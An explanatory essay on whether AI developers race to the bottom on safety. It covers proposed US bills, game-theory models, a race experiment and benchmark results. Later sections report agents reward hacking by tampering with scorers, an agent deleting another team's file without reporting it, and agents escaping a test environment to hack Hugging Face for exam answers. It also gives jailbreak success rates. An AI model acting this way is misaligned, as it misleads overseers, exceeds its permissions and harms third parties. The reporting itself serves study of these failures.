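Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest in that it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. That would give developers a reason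 to protect people who aren't their customers.

Competitor clauses could matter less if the government had the power to block a model, because a strict developer would have less reason to copy a lax one whose model could be kept off the American market. But the power would be less effective against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and the regulator would need to judge models well and act quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. None of the three proposals had passed by early December, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

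## Whether rivals follow the laxest developer: models, an experiment and measurements

Several developers have reserved the right to match a laxer rival, but none appears to have announced doing so. Economists have built simple games to work out when competition would push firms to match such a rival. Two researchers have had people play such a game against each other, and outside testers now compare how the companies' models behave.

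### Releasing a model too early

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two identical firms that each have a new AI model ready. Nobody knows whether the models are safe. Each firm can release its model now, or test it for one period and then release it if the tests find nothing wrong. A safe model earns a profit. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe, after which the firm withdraws it and pays for only part of the damage.

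A firm that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage, such as the data a firm collects from early users and the difficulty of switching. They call it a race to the bottom when both firms release early even though they would earn more if both waited.

The simplest version assumes that testing always detects an unsafe model. Let

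- *λ* be the chance that a model is unsafe,
- *L* be what a sole seller must pay after a catastrophe,
- *P* be the chance that both models are safe,
- *k* be the first mover's share of the later market.

If the two periods count equally, and a sole seller with a safe model earns 1 in each, then

gain from going first = P(k − ½)

expected loss from an early release = λL − (1 − λ)

If the gain exceeds the loss, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait. Between these limits, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so fear of missing out can lead both to release early. The lower limit is half the loss because two firms that release together split the market and each bears half the loss from a catastrophe.

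Suppose a sole seller would earn $100 million in each period and would owe $100 million after a catastrophe. Each model has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and the two share the same flaws, so either both are safe or neither is. The expected loss from an early release is $10 million, which is $55 million in expected liability minus $45 million in expected earnings. The table shows a firm's expected earnings over both periods.

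| First mover's share of the later market | If the rival waits: release / wait | If the rival releases: release / wait | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $26.0m / $22.5m | $17.5m / $9.0m | Both release early |
| 70% | $21.5m / $22.5m | $17.5m / $13.5m | Both release early or both wait |
| 60% | $17.0m / $22.5m | $17.5m / $18.0m | Both wait |

In the top row, each firm ends up with $17.5 million, though each would have had $22.5 million if both had waited. A race also becomes more likely as the two models become more alike. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits can expect to face an established rival.

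Competition can also make firms release too late. When testing is unreliable and the firms' AI systems share flaws, a firm can learn about its own system's flaws from a rival's release, so each may wait for the other to go first. In the model, as the technology gets riskier, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late, and finally to a point where neither would release early even if they coordinated.

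Higher liability would remove the race in this example. Suppose a catastrophe does $1 billion of damage, and customers gain as much from a safe model as its seller earns. Choi and colleagues' formula then puts the right liability at $500 million. At that level, an early release has an expected loss of $230 million, while the gain from going first is at most $22.5 million. In practice, this would work only if a court could trace the harm to the model and the company could pay.

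Choi and colleagues also suggest that governments support open-weight models, which would weaken the first mover's advantage. But their model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, which is impossible once weights are published. A policy that reduces the pressure to release first could therefore lower the access floor.

Neither firm in this game is laxer than the other. Each fears that its rival will finish first, and that fear could make a firm hurry even if every competitor had strong safeguards.

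### When the most reckless player decides

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) comes closer to the case of one permissive developer. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger, which improves the player's chance of winning a prize, but they also raise the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone. That risk depends only on the player with the loosest limits.

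Suppose the player with the loosest limits creates a 5% risk. A rival whose tighter limits would create only a 1% risk on their own leaves the total at 5% and is less likely to win, so it does better by loosening its limits to match. In any stable outcome in which players don't randomise, they all choose the same limits, and how loose these can be depends only on the player who most wants to win. If a small technical lead almost guarantees victory, they all drop their limits entirely, even if the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

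This adds a prize to Hirshleifer's weakest-link model. It applies to a single disaster that any one AI model could cause, but not to accidents, or to misuse if some misusers keep using products with strict safeguards.

Polborn later worked with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda on a model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes the results. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its rivals should slow down too, presumably because they have less need to hurry, and all of them can end up better off. Without such a commitment, firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

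The two models differ on how the number of competitors affects safety. In the Chicago model, each extra firm leads the others to spend more on speed and less on safety. In Polborn's earlier model, competition is most dangerous with two players if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, because with more players a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether another developer would make the rest more reckless.

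The promise in the Chicago model also has to be credible. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, so rivals have little reason to rely on one. A law is harder to reverse. According to the paper that presents the model, firms may support common rules for this reason, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to trade safety for speed.

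A weak legal minimum for safety can make an AI product less safe than no rule would if it applies only to the company that adapts the underlying system. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari showed this in a 2025 model in which one company builds a general AI system and a second adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety and performance, and they share the revenue. When the minimum covers only the second company, the first can invest less in safety and leave the second to bring the product up to the minimum. A suitable standard that covers both companies can raise safety and leave both better off. The model concerns a supplier and its customer, so it doesn't show that a weak minimum would make rival developers laxer.

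### A race in the laboratory

All these models assume that firms calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do instead. They recruited 338 participants online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development under these rules:

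- A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.
- Against a safe opponent, a safe choice earned 1 point and an unsafe choice 2.4. Against an unsafe opponent, they earned 0.6 and 2.
- The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The average length was nine rounds.
- The player in front at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied.
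- A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The table works out a player's expected points in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe choice against an always safe opponent | Both always unsafe | Always safe against an always unsafe opponent |
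|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.2 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 103.0 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 99.4 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

A single unsafe choice against a trusting opponent is very profitable at every level of risk, because it wins the whole prize. Staying safe against an opponent who is always unsafe earns almost nothing. But if both players respond to these incentives by choosing the unsafe option at the higher risk levels, both do much worse than if they had stayed safe.

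Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict how they would play.

Among the other patterns the researchers looked for, the clearest was that players tended to respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices of their own. When two players were level and one had just played safe, the odds that this player would switch to unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. This would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. People who began with an unsafe choice also made more unsafe choices later.

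Players who were behind took more risks than those ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis adjusted for first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest a slight effect in the opposite direction.

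Because the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The patterns are also associations, since each choice depended on everything earlier in the race. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have acted without one.

Companies differ from these players in ways that could push the result in either direction. The players saw each other's choices immediately, whereas a developer often can't tell how good a rival's safeguards are. This gives it less to retaliate against, though it may also think a rival is laxer than it is. In the game, the winner alone suffers from a setback, but much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company, which gives the company less reason to be careful. A company also has staff who can object, customers who can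 leave and regulators who can fine it. The experiment makes it plausible that people match an unsafe rival, but it doesn't measure how often companies do.

### How often AI agents cheat

If the laxest developer set the common standard, other developers' models should become more like its own. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, began publishing results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which show how far apart the models are. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

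One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task by taking a shortcut that makes the work look finished, such as tampering with the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

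The test runs each model through 25 such scenarios repeatedly and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The table combines figures from Gray Swan with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
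| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, though not as bad as the last two in the table.

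The gaps between developers are far too wide for them to be following a shared standard, but a single set of results can't show whether they are moving closer together. Nobody buys an agent because it cheats, so a developer gains nothing by copying this fault from a rival. The test is therefore a poor guide to whether developers would copy a looser rule that some customers want.

Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, although Google made them all under one safety policy. Flash is Google's name for its smaller, faster models, and Gemini 3.8 belongs to an earlier generation than Gemini 4, so age, size and training may all play a part. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the findings, Britain's AISI concluded from its own tests that cheating depends largely on how a company trains a model and not just on how capable the model is.

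In those tests, published in July, five models attempted hacking exercises with explicit rules. Anthropic's two models tried to cheat in 7.8% and 9.1% of runs, and OpenAI's three in 11.4% to 14.1%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats such figures as lower bounds, because the AI monitor checking for cheating may have missed some cases. Anthropic did better than OpenAI in July but worse in Gray Swan's December results. The tests and models differed, but the reversal is a reason not to treat one ranking as a measure of a company's overall caution.

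### Cheating and misuse

Cheating on a task, which lets down an honest user, is a different failure from helping a dishonest user do harm, which misuse safeguards are meant to prevent. A model can avoid either failure and still have the other. For example, an agent that never takes shortcuts could still help build a weapon if its user asked.

Gray Swan tests misuse separately, by measuring how often a jailbreak gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In biology, jailbreaks succeeded in 6.2% of attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon's rate was therefore about twice Astra's, compared with ten times Astra's for cheating.

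AI models still differ widely in how well they resist misuse. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, people tried to get 24 models to break their rules. The most resistant, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts, and the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 3% chance of breaking Terra and a 70% chance of breaking Nemotron. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that two of four leading models resisted the group's attacks in July, while the other two could be broken cheaply.

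These results count against the idea that the laxest developer has already set the common standard for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept much stronger safeguards than some competitors, even though those competitors have been on the market for years. But nobody has a long series of results from the same test, so the results don't rule out that the strict companies' safeguards would have been stronger without lax rivals.

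The two kinds of failure may be connected. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research from August found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Cawley (2026) gives a similar warning in the headline of a report on Gray Swan's tests, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Cheating can also hurt outsiders. The July security incident at Hugging Face began when a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the platform to look for the answers to a cybersecurity exam.

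### Grades and weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades the conduct of AI companies. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

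The grades rely largely on public documents and a survey the institute sent to the companies. The three companies that failed did not answer the survey, which may partly explain their grades. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, objected that the method penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safety controls.

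The ranking shows no sign that companies are converging. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. But the reviewers also found that the top four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". These changes are better evidence of a falling common standard than anything in the test results.

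It is less clear that a permissive developer caused Anthropic's change. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the watchdog group the Midas Project, cites two insiders' explanations for it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, since admitting to them could have meant a slowdown. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both describe the fear of being overtaken that drives the Toulouse model, but a fast rival with good safeguards could cause the same fear.

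xAI shows how little a written policy may demand. Its first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version arrived in August, six months late. That version set a clear limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just below the limit at 49%.

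By September 2026 SpaceX was promoting safety improvements in Grok 4.7, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). Gray Swan's agents built on that model cheated in half of their runs. MASK and the cheating benchmark measure different things, so their results don't show whether Grok became more or less honest over the year.

Stricter companies have also interpreted their own rules leniently. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards to prevent the model from acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The same month, Google released an upgraded version of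 its Deep Think mode and at first cited safety tests of an older model. It later said it had run more tests.

### Whether there is a race to the top

Anthropic's leaders hope for the reverse of a race to the bottom. If a leading developer shows that it can follow a safety practice and still succeed commercially, customers and staff may come to expect that practice, and other companies may have to adopt it. Amodei describes one version of this, in which job candidates tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic.

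Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within three months. Meta took 17 months, and xAI released a draft at about the same time as Meta, in February 2025. By then, the main American developers had promised world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would maintain such frameworks, and xAI's draft was due under that promise. Competition may explain why OpenAI moved quickly, but the slower companies seem to have responded at least partly to governments.

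The frameworks spread mainly as documents. The companies chose their own thresholds and judged whether they had met them, which allowed the disputes over Codex and Grok to arise. The leading companies later weakened the most demanding part of the early frameworks, the promise to pause. Practices that are easy to adopt seem to spread more widely than those that could delay a product. Access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic and then OpenAI granted in autumn 2026, falls somewhere in between, and it is too early to tell whether others will follow.

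A race to the top also needs somebody to reward the safer company. Businesses have a reason to avoid an agent that deletes a colleague's files, and Gray Swan intends its tracker to help them choose. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results in Gray Swan's cheating test, which is consistent with developers competing to fix faults that annoy their customers. The result doesn't prove that they do, because OpenAI also had the Hugging Face incident to learn from, and both companies may just have trained their models better.

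Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against misuse, because that protection mostly benefits strangers. Some prefer fewer built-in limits, as Mistral's reply suggests, and X reported record engagement while Grok was generating images that undressed people. Tracking whether companies gain or lose sales after a safety ranking appears would test the claim better, but nobody seems to have measured this well yet.

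A race to the top can also be slow and incomplete. A follower that takes 17 months to publish a policy can release several models before then, and a practice adopted by four of nine developers protects only the users of those four. The incentive to follow also disappears once a company decides its customers don't care. At that point, Gallagher argues, somebody other than the developers has to write the minimum standard. She compares this to company accounting, where an independent board sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. California's law on safety frameworks has no comparable body, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for companies with annual revenue in the tens of billions.
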